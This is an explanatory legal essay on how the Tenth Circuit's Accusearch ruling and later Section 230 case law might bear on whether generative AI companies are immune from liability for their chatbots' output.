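# FTC v. Accusearch and whether generative AI models "develop" content under Section 230

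## The statute, the phone-record website and how generative models work

*Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc.* (2009) is a decision by the Tenth Circuit, a US appeals court, against a company that sold people's confidential telephone records through a website. Section 230, a 1996 statute (47 U.S.C. § 230), stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. The judges held that Accusearch could not use Section 230 because it had helped to "develop" the records, even though phone companies had compiled them and outside researchers had obtained them.

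Lawyers now ask whether the same reasoning applies to generative models, which are AI systems that produce new text, images or other media in response to a prompt. Because a model learns from material other people made and responds to users' requests, the company that runs it can argue that the words come from others. Accusearch made much the same argument about its phone records. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, suggested that a court might see a similarity to Accusearch even where a model only assembles other people's claims into new text. Companies have since begun to claim Section 230 protection in court for their chatbots' output, according to *HR 117* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a resolution calling for reform of the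 statute. If a company loses that protection, the plaintiff must still prove the underlying claim, such as defamation.

### Why Congress passed Section 230

Section 230 began as a response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. Prodigy ran a computer network with at least two million subscribers. An anonymous user of Money Talk, its bulletin board for investors, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel.

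Defamation law offered two models for such a service. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, while a bookshop or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was selling. In 1991 a federal court treated the network CompuServe like a bookshop because it had little or no editorial control over the publications it carried. Prodigy was a harder case because it had advertised itself as a family-oriented service and compared itself to a newspaper. It also ran software that screened posts for offensive language and contracted with "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines. Justice Stuart Ain held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, despite its objection that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. He also rejected the fear that networks would respond by giving up moderation, reasoning that customers might well pay for a more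 controlled service and so make the added legal risk worth bearing.

Stratton Oakmont later dropped the suit in a settlement. Prodigy said it was sorry for any injury to the firm's reputation but accepted no responsibility, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, a notice from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The ruling had still given online services a bad incentive to leave offensive posts up. A service risked a publisher's liability for every libel it missed if it deleted some posts, but could hope to be treated like a bookshop if it deleted nothing.

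Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden sponsored the provision that became Section 230. In the conference report of January 1996, the negotiators of the final bill wrote that one of the provision's specific purposes was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont* and similar decisions. They objected that courts had treated services as publishers of content "that is not their own" because those services had tried to restrict objectionable material. The law professor Eric Goldman reproduces the report in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*.

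That phrase matters for AI, and so does a later description of the statute by Cox, one of its sponsors. Cox (2020) wrote that its fundamental principle is that "content creators should be liable for any illegal content they ...", while platforms are generally protected unless they are "complicit in the development of illegal content". Cox wrote this twenty-four years after the statute passed, and the statute itself uses the word "responsible", not "complicit". The meaning of "responsible" has required considerable interpretation.

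### What a defendant must show

The operative sentence, § 230(c)(1), bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and a third overrides inconsistent state law. The statute's exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

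Courts soon read the sentence broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled that Section 230 protected AOL from a suit by Kenneth Zeran. An anonymous user had falsely named Zeran as the seller of merchandise mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, and he had repeatedly reported the posts to AOL. Under the bookshop rule, that notice could have made AOL liable, but the court held that Section 230 had displaced that rule too.

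A defendant has to meet three conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to lose the protection.

The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, which the statute defines as one that gives "computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Most websites meet this definition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency that sued Accusearch, argued that Accusearch's site did not, because its visitors could not interact with each other. The Tenth Circuit was reluctant to agree, but did not decide the question. The definition does not mention interaction among users, and the FTC's reading would also have denied protection to a site that posted medical-journal articles. A chatbot that many people reach through a company's servers fits the definition about as well as a website does.

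Section 230 also requires that the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, so it does not help a defendant that broke a duty unrelated to publishing. Judge Tymkovich, in a separate opinion, would have decided the case on this ground. In his view, the FTC was attacking the way Accusearch did business, including its payments to people who broke the law to get records, and a shop that handed over the same records on paper would have faced the same complaint. The two judges in the majority doubted this, because Accusearch would not have broken the FTC Act had it not "published" the records, but they chose not to rest the decision on the point.

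Finally, the information must come from another information content provider. That term covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. Because of the words "in part", one item of information can have several providers, so a service may lose its protection for a text even if somebody else supplied most of it. The Tenth Circuit decided *Accusearch* on this condition alone, and most of the argument about AI concerns it.

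The law around the sentence is still changing. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and the rest of the far West, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, a running collection of posts on the website Techdirt, sharply criticizes that ruling on the ground that the statute's main value was getting weak cases thrown out at the earliest moment. In December 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill that would repeal the statute two years after the bill's enactment, and in June 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as still pending.

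### Abika.com

Accusearch Inc., a Wyoming company owned by its president, Jay Patel, sold searches on named individuals through its website, Abika.com. Some searches drew on government records such as court dockets and tax liens, and others offered "Romantic Preferences", "Personality traits" and "Rumors".

From February 2003 to January 2006 the site also advertised telephone records. A customer could order "details of incoming or outgoing calls" for any phone number, prepaid calling card or internet phone, and the site promised searches in every country. Cellphone records listed the numbers dialed and usually the date, time and length of each call. Landline records had the same details except the time of day.

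To place an order, a customer paid Accusearch an "administrative search fee" and chose a type of search, but not a researcher. Accusearch forwarded the request to an outside researcher who could fill it. The researcher found the records, sent them to Accusearch and billed Accusearch for the work. Accusearch then emailed the results to the customer and posted them to the customer's account on the site. The customer and the researcher never dealt with each other. Only boilerplate on the site and in Accusearch's emails disclosed that the researchers existed, and it gave no contact details for them. Accusearch called itself an intermediary, which was accurate in the sense that everything passed through it.

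Brokers had almost no lawful way to fill such an order. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbids phone companies from disclosing a customer's call records without the customer's approval, with a few exceptions such as billing, fraud prevention and emergencies. Anyone who wanted a stranger's records therefore had to deceive the phone company, steal from it or get it to break the law. The usual method was pretexting, which means calling the phone company and posing as the customer. The FTC's *Internet Data Brokers and Pretexting* (2006), testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that the five brokers the agency had sued that year, including Accusearch, charged between $65 and $180 for a set of records, and that the firm advertising the records often hired someone else to do the pretexting.

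Accusearch said it had trusted its researchers, who had to give assurances that they would obey the law. It also said it stopped selling phone records in January 2006, after learning that a subsidiary of one researcher might have obtained data by fraud. The trial judge called the claim of "blissful ignorance" implausible, citing emails between Accusearch and its suppliers that made clear the suppliers were using underhanded means. The Tenth Circuit agreed that Accusearch knew what they were doing, and relied heavily on that finding in its ruling. Such knowledge is among the facts hardest to apply to a company whose model has produced a libel that nobody at the company expected.

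### From the complaint to the appeal

FTC staff searched the web for sellers of phone records and made undercover purchases. On May 1, 2006, the FTC sued five sellers in federal courts around the country. It charged Accusearch and Patel with an unfair practice under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

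Accusearch answered that it had broken no law, because the Telecommunications Act binds phone companies and not the people who buy from them. That reading of the Telecommunications Act may well have been right, but it did not matter. Congress defined unfairness by the injury a practice does, so that the FTC can act against harmful practices that no specific law yet covers. (Congress made the sale of confidential phone records a crime later in 2006, after Accusearch had left the trade.)

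On September 28, 2007, Judge William Downes of the federal district court in Wyoming gave the FTC summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to the FTC (2008), he found that the sales had exposed people to stalkers and abusers, cost them money for new carriers and better security, and caused real emotional harm. Downes rejected Accusearch's Section 230 defense because the claim did not treat the company as a publisher and because the company was itself a provider of the information. He accepted that phone companies had created the records and that Accusearch had changed little in them. But he held that by soliciting orders and buying the records for resale, Accusearch had "participated in the creation or development of the information", as quoted in lawyer Martin Samson's online summary of the order, *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch, Inc.*

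Goldman (2007), in *Vendor of Illicit Phone Records Not Protected by 230*, liked the result but immediately criticized this reasoning. Goldman could not see how reselling an unmodified record could count as "creation" or "development", and would have relied instead on the difference between a venue such as eBay, where other people sell things, and a retailer that sells on its own account. Goldman also thought the judge had drawn contested inferences against Accusearch that should have been left for trial.

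Downes ordered Accusearch to give up the $199,692.71 it had made from phone records. The injunction barred it from trading in such records unless the law clearly allowed it, and from selling other personal information about consumers without their written permission unless the information came lawfully from public sources. Accusearch appealed, arguing that the injunction was unnecessary and too broad. It had waived the argument about breadth by submitting the disputed wording to the court as agreed with the FTC. On June 29, 2009, the Tenth Circuit affirmed the judgment in full. Downes had simply asserted that resale was development, but the appeal judges defined the word and set out a separate test of responsibility.

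### How a generative model produces an answer

A developer trains a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the internet and most of it written by people with no connection to the developer. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text (a word or part of a word), and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. To answer a prompt, the model calculates which pieces are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It does not normally copy out a stored passage, although it can reproduce passages from its training text. The same prompt can yield different answers, as CRS noted, and some answers contain false statements, often called hallucinations, that appear neither in the model's sources nor in the user's prompt. Before release, the developer usually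 trains the model further on sample answers written by paid workers or on those workers' ratings of the model's answers, so the developer's instructions to the workers influence what the model tends to write. Many products also search the web and add the text of the pages they find to the prompt. The answer may then closely follow a page with a known author, garble it, or add something the author never wrote.

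## What the court meant by "development" and "responsible"

The Tenth Circuit had to interpret two words in the statute, "development" and "responsible". Judge Hartz, writing for the majority, first decided that selling confidential phone records online "develops" them, and then that Accusearch was responsible for that development.

### Development as unwrapping

Accusearch argued that it had not developed the phone records. In the dictionary, "develop" can mean to make something new or to come into existence, and the phone companies had compiled the records before Accusearch saw them.

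The Tenth Circuit agreed that "development" can have these senses but rejected them for this statute. Congress wrote "creation or development", and in both of Accusearch's senses, developing something means creating it. The word "development" would then add nothing to the statute, and courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant.

Hartz therefore looked for the word's core meaning. The word comes from the Old French *desveloper*, to unwrap, and he found that the dictionary definitions mostly concern drawing something out so that it becomes visible, active or usable. Chemicals develop a photograph by exposing its latent image, and people develop land by using its untapped potential. One definition was "to make actually available or usable" something that was only potentially so before. Accusearch had done this to the phone records when it exposed them to public view, even though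 it had written none of them.

The argument about idle words shows that "development" must cover something besides creation, but not how much. Almost every publisher brings information to people who could not see it before, as a message board does when it displays a stranger's libel. Goldman (2009), in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit*, asked whether the definition makes "develop" a synonym for "publish". If it does, Section 230 defeats its own purpose, because the services it protects for publishing other people's information would all be developers of it.

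### Responsibility as fault

Writing for the majority, Hartz said he would discuss "responsible" enough to "assuage concern" that such a broad meaning of "development" would undermine the statute's purpose. The court's reading of "responsible" limits the effect of that broad meaning, so a reader who looks only at the definition of "development" will think the ruling is much broader than it is.

Section 230 does not define "responsible" either. Hartz observed that responsibility for harm usually implies a moral judgment, and he listed blame, fault, guilt and culpability as synonyms. A service is therefore not responsible for offensive content if its conduct was neutral toward what makes the content offensive. People would not ordinarily hold a highway's builder responsible for a bank robber's escape, even though the highway made the escape easier. Hartz thought this reading suited Section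 230's purpose of protecting services when independent people use them to supply harmful material.

From this he drew the specific encouragement test, under which a service is responsible for developing such material only if it in some way "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about ...". "Offensive" here means whatever exposes the defendant to liability, which the opinion also calls the "offending content".

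The offending content in Accusearch's case was the disclosed confidential information. Accusearch solicited orders for it, paid researchers to find it and charged customers for it, knowing that the researchers used fraud or other illegal means. The majority concluded that these actions "were intended to generate such content". Hartz did not rank these facts or say which of them a plaintiff must prove, and he expressly declined to define "responsible" for every case.

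### The court's own comparisons

Accusearch's best precedent was *Ben Ezra, Weinstein, & Co. v. America Online* (2000), an earlier Tenth Circuit decision. AOL bought stock prices and share volumes from a vendor and displayed them to its users. One company sued, alleging that its figures had been wrong on three occasions, and AOL won under Section 230. Accusearch argued that AOL had also ordered information from a supplier for publication online, so ordering information could not be enough to make a company the developer of that information.

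Hartz replied that Accusearch had misidentified the relevant information. The plaintiff in *Ben Ezra* was suing over errors in stock quotes. AOL had ordered the quotes but had not asked for the errors, and it had emailed the vendor to request corrections. Hartz added that the reasoning would have been different if AOL had ordered something inherently unlawful, such as child pornography or data protected by contract.

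Much therefore depends on how a court describes the offending content. AOL asked for the content in *Ben Ezra* if it is described as "stock quotes", but not if it is described as "wrong stock quotes". Accusearch could not draw that distinction because the harm came from the phone records it had ordered, which were unlawful to buy whether or not they were accurate.

The majority found support in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a Ninth Circuit decision about a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then to choose preferences on the same points from preset answers. A person seeking a room, for example, had to say whether they would live with "Straight or gay" men, only straight men, only gay men or no men. The site posted the answers on profile pages.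 The Ninth Circuit held that the site became a developer of these preferences, at least in part, by requiring people to disclose them, even though the preferences were the users' own. Hartz thought Accusearch's responsibility was "more pronounced", since offending material was the reason its phone-record business existed.

Menus alone do not make a site a developer. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (9th Cir. 2003), an unknown person created a bawdy dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano by writing an essay and answering more than fifty multiple-choice questions, some of which offered sexually suggestive answers. The dating site kept its protection because, as the same court later explained in *Roommates.com*, its menus "did absolutely nothing to enhance the defamatory sting of the message" and did not encourage libel or make it easier. The menus were neutral tools that a truthful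 subscriber and a malicious impostor would have used in the same way, whereas nobody could complete the Roommates.com form without answering the questions at issue in that case.

### Encouragement and contribution

The other test that courts use, the material contribution test, comes from *Roommates.com*. Under it, a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Hartz quoted this sentence, wrote that it "applies to Accusearch's role", and added that Accusearch had "contributed mightily" to its researchers' unlawful conduct.

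The two tests overlap, but encouragement concerns what a service invites or induces other people to do, while contribution concerns how far the service's own acts help to make the content unlawful. A gossip site that invites scandal may encourage libel without adding a word to any post. A company that garbles an accurate record contributes to the falsehood without encouraging anybody. Hartz also made encouragement a necessary condition, writing that a service is responsible "only if" it specifically encourages what is offensive, whereas the *Roommates.com* sentence makes material contribution sufficient. Both statements can be true only if material contribution always involves encouragement.

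The majority did not discuss whether the specific encouragement test differs from the material contribution test in *Roommates.com*. Hartz stated the first as his own conclusion, then cited *Roommates.com* as support from another circuit. Accusearch failed both tests on the same facts, so he did not need to choose between them. Some later readers treat the two tests as one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* lists *Accusearch* among the decisions that endorse the material contribution wording. That is accurate, but it leaves out the stricter-sounding sentence that Hartz put first.

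### Judge Tymkovich's concurrence

Judge Tymkovich agreed that Accusearch should lose but thought the majority had unnecessarily stretched both "responsible" and "development." He mainly objected that protection would now depend on motive. A site that sought out information in good faith might keep its protection, while one that acquired the same information in bad faith would become its developer. He called this an "amorphous analysis of the motivations" of the company.

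The opinion partly supports him on this, since the majority relied on what Accusearch knew and intended. But when Hartz discussed *Ben Ezra* and imagined AOL ordering inherently unlawful data, he did not add that AOL would have had to know the data was unlawful. This suggests that what a company orders may matter more than why it orders it. The opinion does not settle whether knowledge is necessary or was merely strong evidence in this case.

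Tymkovich would have avoided the question. He thought Section 230 protects publishers from liability for the content of other people's information, but not for their own conduct in acquiring it. He borrowed a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit asked whether the duty the defendant allegedly violated came from its role as a publisher or speaker. He also cited trial-court rulings that denied protection to a search engine for selling priority in its search results and to eBay for its own statements about the safety of auctions.

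Tymkovich then went through the FTC's complaint, in which the agency accused Accusearch of obtaining records by false pretenses, or causing others to do so, and then selling them. He argued that every business has a duty not to do such things, whether it works from a website or a shop. He conceded that publishing the phone data online, "by itself, may very well be protected".

The majority replied that there would have been no violation without publication, and that it did not matter whether Accusearch could have run the same business offline. This answer is weak because it shows only that publication was necessary to the violation, which is also true of many claims that have little to do with publishing. The Fourth Circuit rejected such a "but-for" test in *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (Richardson, 2022), giving the example of an earlier suit against Amazon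 over a product that set a buyer's house on fire. Amazon's listing was a necessary cause of the sale, yet the plaintiff was suing Amazon as a seller. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, a claim treats a defendant as a publisher only if it imposes liability for passing information to third parties and does so because the content is improper. The *Accusearch* majority could perhaps have met that standard too, because disclosing the records was harmful due to their confidentiality, but it did not make the argument.

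Goldman disliked the concurrence as well. He argued that its distinction between speech and conduct hardly helps, because Accusearch's business was reselling information, which means republishing it. He also objected to the comparison with a physical shop, because Congress deliberately gave online publishers a protection that offline ones lack, and judges must apply it even if they find the difference odd.

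Goldman concluded more broadly that bad facts had made bad law. Accusearch was always going to lose because its product was illegal, it knew this, and the plaintiff was the FTC, so the judges did not need to reason carefully. They relied on neutrality without defining it, as the Ninth Circuit had done when it used the phrase "neutral tools" five times in *Roommates.com*. Goldman worried most about online retailers that sell other people's content on their own account, and thought it might have been cleaner to hold Accusearch liable for the advertising copy it had written itself. Goldman suggested reading the case as one in which judges refused to let Section 230 protect a company that had come too close to someone else's crime. That may well describe how the judges felt about Accusearch, but it gives later courts very little to apply.

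### How later courts used the ruling

The Sixth Circuit considered the encouragement idea in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). Nik Richie ran TheDirty.com, which Judge Gibbons's opinion called "a user-generated tabloid". Users sent in gossip anonymously, and Richie chose what to publish and added his own remarks. Posts about Sarah Jones, a Kentucky teacher and cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals, alleged that she had slept with the team's players and had sexually transmitted infections. Richie refused to remove the first post and wrote under a later one, "Why are all high school teachers freaks in the sack?" According to Justia's *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't* (2014), a jury awarded Jones $38,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

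The trial court had denied Richie protection partly because the site's name and his choice of posts encouraged unlawful content. A federal court in Maryland had already used the *Accusearch* wording against him in another case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Denies Section 230 Immunity to for User Posts* (2013) reports that the Maryland court let the plaintiff gather evidence on whether Richie's comments "specifically encourage[]" what was offensive in the posts.

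The Sixth Circuit threw out the Jones verdict. It rejected the trial court's "encouragement test of immunity", as Holland & Knight (2014) put it, in favor of the material contribution test. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that Richie did not pay for posts or require users to defame anyone, and that his own comments were not defamatory. Accusearch, by contrast, had paid for the very thing that was unlawful. The Sixth Circuit's decision is therefore compatible with the result in *Accusearch*, but it leaves much less room for a plaintiff whose only evidence is that a site welcomed bad behavior.

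The Second Circuit has received the ruling more warmly. In *Federal Trade Commission v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), LeadClick managed a network of online advertisers for LeanSpa, a seller of weight-loss products. Some of these advertisers used fake news sites. LeadClick recruited and paid them, knowing that such sites were common in the trade, and its employees sometimes suggested edits, including claiming a smaller weight loss to look more "realistic". It also bought advertising space on real news sites to resell to them. The judges quoted specific encouragement and material contribution together, as if they were one rule, and held that LeadClick had helped to develop the deceptive pages. As an alternative ground, they cited Tymkovich's position, which his colleagues had not adopted, and held that LeadClick was answerable for its own deceptive conduct and not as a publisher of other people's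 words.

The Second Circuit returned to the encouragement wording in August 2025, in *United States v. EZ Lynk*. EZ Lynk ran a kind of app store for software that customizes cars, and some of that software defeated emission controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the makers of that software, in one case about two years before EZ Lynk's system went on sale. The judges inferred that EZ Lynk had "deliberately courted" these makers and so might have specifically encouraged what was unlawful. They reversed a ruling in EZ Lynk's favor. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* objected that every app store works with developers to make their apps compatible. The objection has force if ordinary technical help counts as encouragement, but less if the partner's product has no purpose except the unlawful one, which would bring the case close to *Accusearch*.

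*Henderson*, the 2022 case in which the Fourth Circuit rejected the but-for test, separates the two tests more clearly than any of these cases. The defendant, Public Data, bought or collected public records, including criminal records, and sold searches of them. The complaint alleged that it removed details such as the outcome of charges and substituted its own brief summaries. One plaintiff, Robert McBride, did not get a job after an employer saw a report suggesting that he had been convicted of every offense listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges. The CFPB (2021), the federal consumer-finance regulator, had cited *Accusearch* in a joint brief with the FTC and North Carolina, but the Fourth Circuit adopted the material contribution test without relying on *Accusearch*.

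Richardson held that a service may format and edit other people's content but becomes a provider of that content when it changes the substance in a way that makes it unlawful. He compared such a change to a kidnapper cutting letters out of a magazine to make a ransom note, which alters the magazine but would not ordinarily be called editing. On the facts alleged, Public Data received accurate records, but they were misleading by the time it sold them.

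This reasoning did not require Public Data to have wanted the errors or asked anyone for them. If a court had applied the specific encouragement test literally, Public Data could have argued that it was as indifferent to mistakes as AOL had been in *Ben Ezra*. But Public Data allegedly made the mistakes itself, whereas AOL's came from a vendor. Hartz framed his test for a company that obtained material from others, and it fits poorly where the company itself introduced the errors. The Fourth Circuit did not need to decide whether Public Data had also "created" the misleading report, although that may be the more natural word.

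The Tenth Circuit has had chances to clarify its test but has not done so. In *General Steel v. Chumley* (2016), a steel company sued a competitor over web posts and search advertisements. The trial judge protected three posts that only linked to other people's content, but refused to protect seventeen others and the advertisements, according to Justia's *General Steel Domestic Sales v. Chumley* (2016). The Tenth Circuit dismissed the competitor's appeal on the view that Section 230 is not an immunity from suit, which the Ninth Circuit also adopted in 2026. The competitor therefore had to wait for a final judgment before appealing. That rule means fewer disputes about "development" reach the appeal judges, since many cases settle first.

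*Roland v. Letgo* (2024) was a suit over murders that the plaintiffs linked to Letgo, an online marketplace. At an early stage, the trial court cited *Accusearch* and refused Letgo Section 230 protection because Letgo had allegedly contributed "in part" to a representation that a user was "verified". It later dismissed the suit for other reasons. Goldman (2024), in *Online Marketplace Defeats Lawsuit Over Murder*, called the Section 230 ruling "obviously problematic". The Tenth Circuit affirmed the dismissal, mainly because the plaintiffs could not show that Letgo's lack of verification had caused the killings, and did not reach the Section 230 question.

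## Whether a model's output is someone else's information

A company that wants Section 230 protection for its chatbot's answer has to identify someone else who provided the information in it. The obvious candidates are the people who wrote the model's training text and the user who wrote the prompt. The company's opponents say the company provided the answer itself, through its model.

Since one text can have several providers, the company has to show that its own contribution to an answer was neither creation nor development, not just that other people also contributed.

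### The authors, the user and the company

The argument for treating a model's output as someone else's information is that the model draws only on other people's writing. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes an article by Veronica Arias, who argues that developers train their models but all the content comes from third parties, so the platform cannot be the speaker.

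One objection to this argument is that everybody learns words from other people. The advocacy group Public Knowledge mocks the argument as "Not my fault, I learned it on YouTube!" The law professor Eugene Volokh develops the objection on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Courts protect a person who copies someone else's passage into a post. But a person who takes each word from a different web page and arranges them into a new accusation has created that accusation, and Volokh thinks the same is true of an AI company. The test, on his view, is whether anyone else had already made the accusation.

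Volokh adds two practical reasons. A chatbot's false answer may be more damaging than a false blog post because readers judge it by what they think of the chatbot rather than of an individual blogger. And the victim of an ordinary online libel can, at least in theory, sue whoever wrote it, but would have no one to sue if Section 230 covered a libel that a model invented.

In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (March 2023), Jess Miers argued that ChatGPT is "entirely driven by third-party input" and produces nothing until a user prompts it. She compared it to the "additional comments" box on Roommates.com, which the Ninth Circuit protected because the site did not ask users to write anything unlawful there. Miers also relied on the training text, but in the comments under the article she conceded that this argument "isn't the strongest" and put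 more weight on the user's role. According to The Regulatory Review, Louis Shaheen reads the statute's wording similarly but considers the resulting protection overbroad and harmful. He would require companies to take preventive measures before claiming it.

The comparison with a comment box is weak because a comment box displays what the user typed, while a chatbot returns different text. Someone who asks a chatbot about a local politician supplies a name and a question. If the chatbot answers that the politician took bribes, the prompt helped to cause that statement but did not contain it.

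Miers has since changed her mind. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Reason, January 2026), she says chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the companies at least partial creators of the output and puts them outside Section 230. She now favors a new immunity designed for generative AI, and still finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

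The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* defends Section 230 protection, arguing that most companies offering language models resemble interactive computer services rather than information content providers. This treats the categories as mutually exclusive, but a company can be both, as Roommates.com was.

The technology-policy scholar Matt Perault made an early case against the companies in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (February 2023). ZDNET's *ChatGPT won't enjoy same protection under Section 230 as social media* quotes his prediction that courts will "likely find" language models to be information content providers. He made an exception for a model that only ranks search results or highlights passages in them, as Truth on the Market's *How Will the Law Deal with AI Getting Facts Wrong?* (2023) notes. Perault was not pleased with his conclusion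 because he feared that lawsuits would make companies restrict their products, and he wanted Congress to extend some protection to them.

Section 230's sponsors, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have also suggested that their law does not cover generative AI. According to *Reason*, Cox told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal. Courts need not follow an opinion that a sponsor gives twenty-seven years after the vote, and Cox assumes the disputed point that ChatGPT "creates" the content. The two sponsors sounded less certain that September, when they published a *Fortune* article whose title calls AI "uncharted territory" (cited in Gilchrist, *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States*).

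A company might also argue that the chatbot is the other provider. But the statute requires a "person or entity", which software probably is not, and the argument would leave victims with nobody to sue. Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, whose essay The Regulatory Review also covers, think that attributing an output to the tool, the user or the developer is partly a choice about values, and that lawmakers should first decide which values they want to advance. That is sensible advice for Congress, but a judge deciding a libel suit has to apply the existing statute.

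### Search results and autocomplete

Defenders of Section 230 protection for generative AI rely on cases about search engines, which also use software to turn other people's text into an answer. The leading example is Judge Sutton's 2016 Sixth Circuit opinion in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his own name and found an entry that read "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N . . . Colin O'Kroley v Pringle". He had never been involved in such a case. *Search Engine Snippets Protected By Section 230* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the linked page summarized a child-indecency case and then listed O'Kroley's unrelated lawsuit. O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion and lost because somebody else had written the text and Google had only provided access to it and reproduced it. Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font, but these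 edits did not contribute materially to the alleged libel.

Autocomplete looks even closer to a language model, since both predict what comes next. According to CRS, two federal trial courts have protected search engines from defamation claims over their suggested search terms. They reasoned that a suggestion shows only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with the term. CRS thought this reasoning could extend to a model that predicts the next word of a sentence.

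In both kinds of case, though, someone else had supplied the text or made the connection. A model can link a person's name to a crime when nobody has ever done so, and its use of prediction does not mean that someone else provided the link.

Volokh accepts the search-engine cases for this reason. In June 2026 he wrote in a Reason post, *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, that under American law Google would potentially be liable for its AI's answers but not for its search results. A court in Munich had just made the same distinction. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, had tied two publishers to scams, a connection that appeared in none of the linked pages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own content. They were not applying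 Section 230, so the ruling is useful only as a comparison.

### Between retrieval and creation

Some scholars doubt that all outputs have the same source. Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023), in *Authorbots*, a law professor and a computer scientist, sort ChatGPT's answers into four cases:

- The answer has no basis in the training text. ChatGPT is then probably a provider of it, at least in part, and Section 230 does not apply.
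- The answer restates a claim from the training text in other words. Most courts treat restating and summarizing as a publisher's ordinary work, so protection is likely.
- The answer repeats a claim word for word, or nearly so. Courts would probably treat it as retrieved, whatever happened inside the model.
- The answer depends on the user's prompt, as when a leading question draws out a libel that a neutral question would not. The result is uncertain.

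When discussing answers that depend on the user's prompt, they quote the specific encouragement test from *Accusearch* and point out that ChatGPT is not designed to produce libels. On their reading, the ruling helps the company, and they expected Section 230 to protect ChatGPT's developers in many cases.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) places products on a spectrum according to their design, from a search engine that retrieves text, which Section 230 probably covers, to a "creative engine", which it probably does not. A basic model usually falls near the creative end, while a system that can only quote existing pages is much more likely to be covered. A system that searches for pages and then summarizes them falls in between, because it may add claims that no page contains. A link to a real source could even make things worse by lending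 credibility to an invented claim.

A model's output looks more like the company's own speech if the company trained it on sample answers written by paid contractors, and more like third-party content if the company used ratings from ordinary users. Henderson and colleagues consider the first method technically safer, but a company that uses it gives up some of its legal protection, which discourages its use. They also note that a company hosting someone else's model is probably protected even if the model's creator is not.

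Parts of this 2023 work are out of date. Bambauer and Surdeanu called ChatGPT "an auto-completion tool on steroids" and thought that few people took its answers seriously. They wrote that "GPTs regurgitate", which makes an output sound like recycled third-party text. Current models can work out answers that appear nowhere in their training text. Miers similarly based her 2023 argument on the view that the technology could not operate without close human guidance. She wrote only "who knows" about an AI acting without any human prompting. AI agents now carry out long tasks from a single instruction, so their output often has only a remote connection to anything a user typed.

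Bambauer and Surdeanu also assumed that nobody could trace an answer to its source, so a plaintiff could hardly ever prove that ChatGPT had invented a statement rather than repeated one. Many products now search the web and link to the pages they use, so a court can compare the answer with the page. Even when nobody can trace the source, the missing evidence may hurt the company more than the plaintiff, because a defendant usually has to prove its own defense, and a company that cannot identify another provider will struggle to prove that there was one.

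The four cases are still valid because they depend on how an answer relates to its source, not on how the model works. The spectrum is also still valid, but a single answer may now quote one page, paraphrase another and add an inference found in neither. A court would therefore have to look at the particular sentence that harmed the plaintiff.

Later articles mostly predict that the companies will lose. Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, expects courts to deny protection to AI systems that contribute materially to creating or developing content.

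### The comparison with Accusearch

CRS suggests that a court may see a similarity between *Accusearch* and a model that only assembles existing facts or claims. This goes further than most of these writers do, but CRS gives the idea one sentence and does not explain the similarity.

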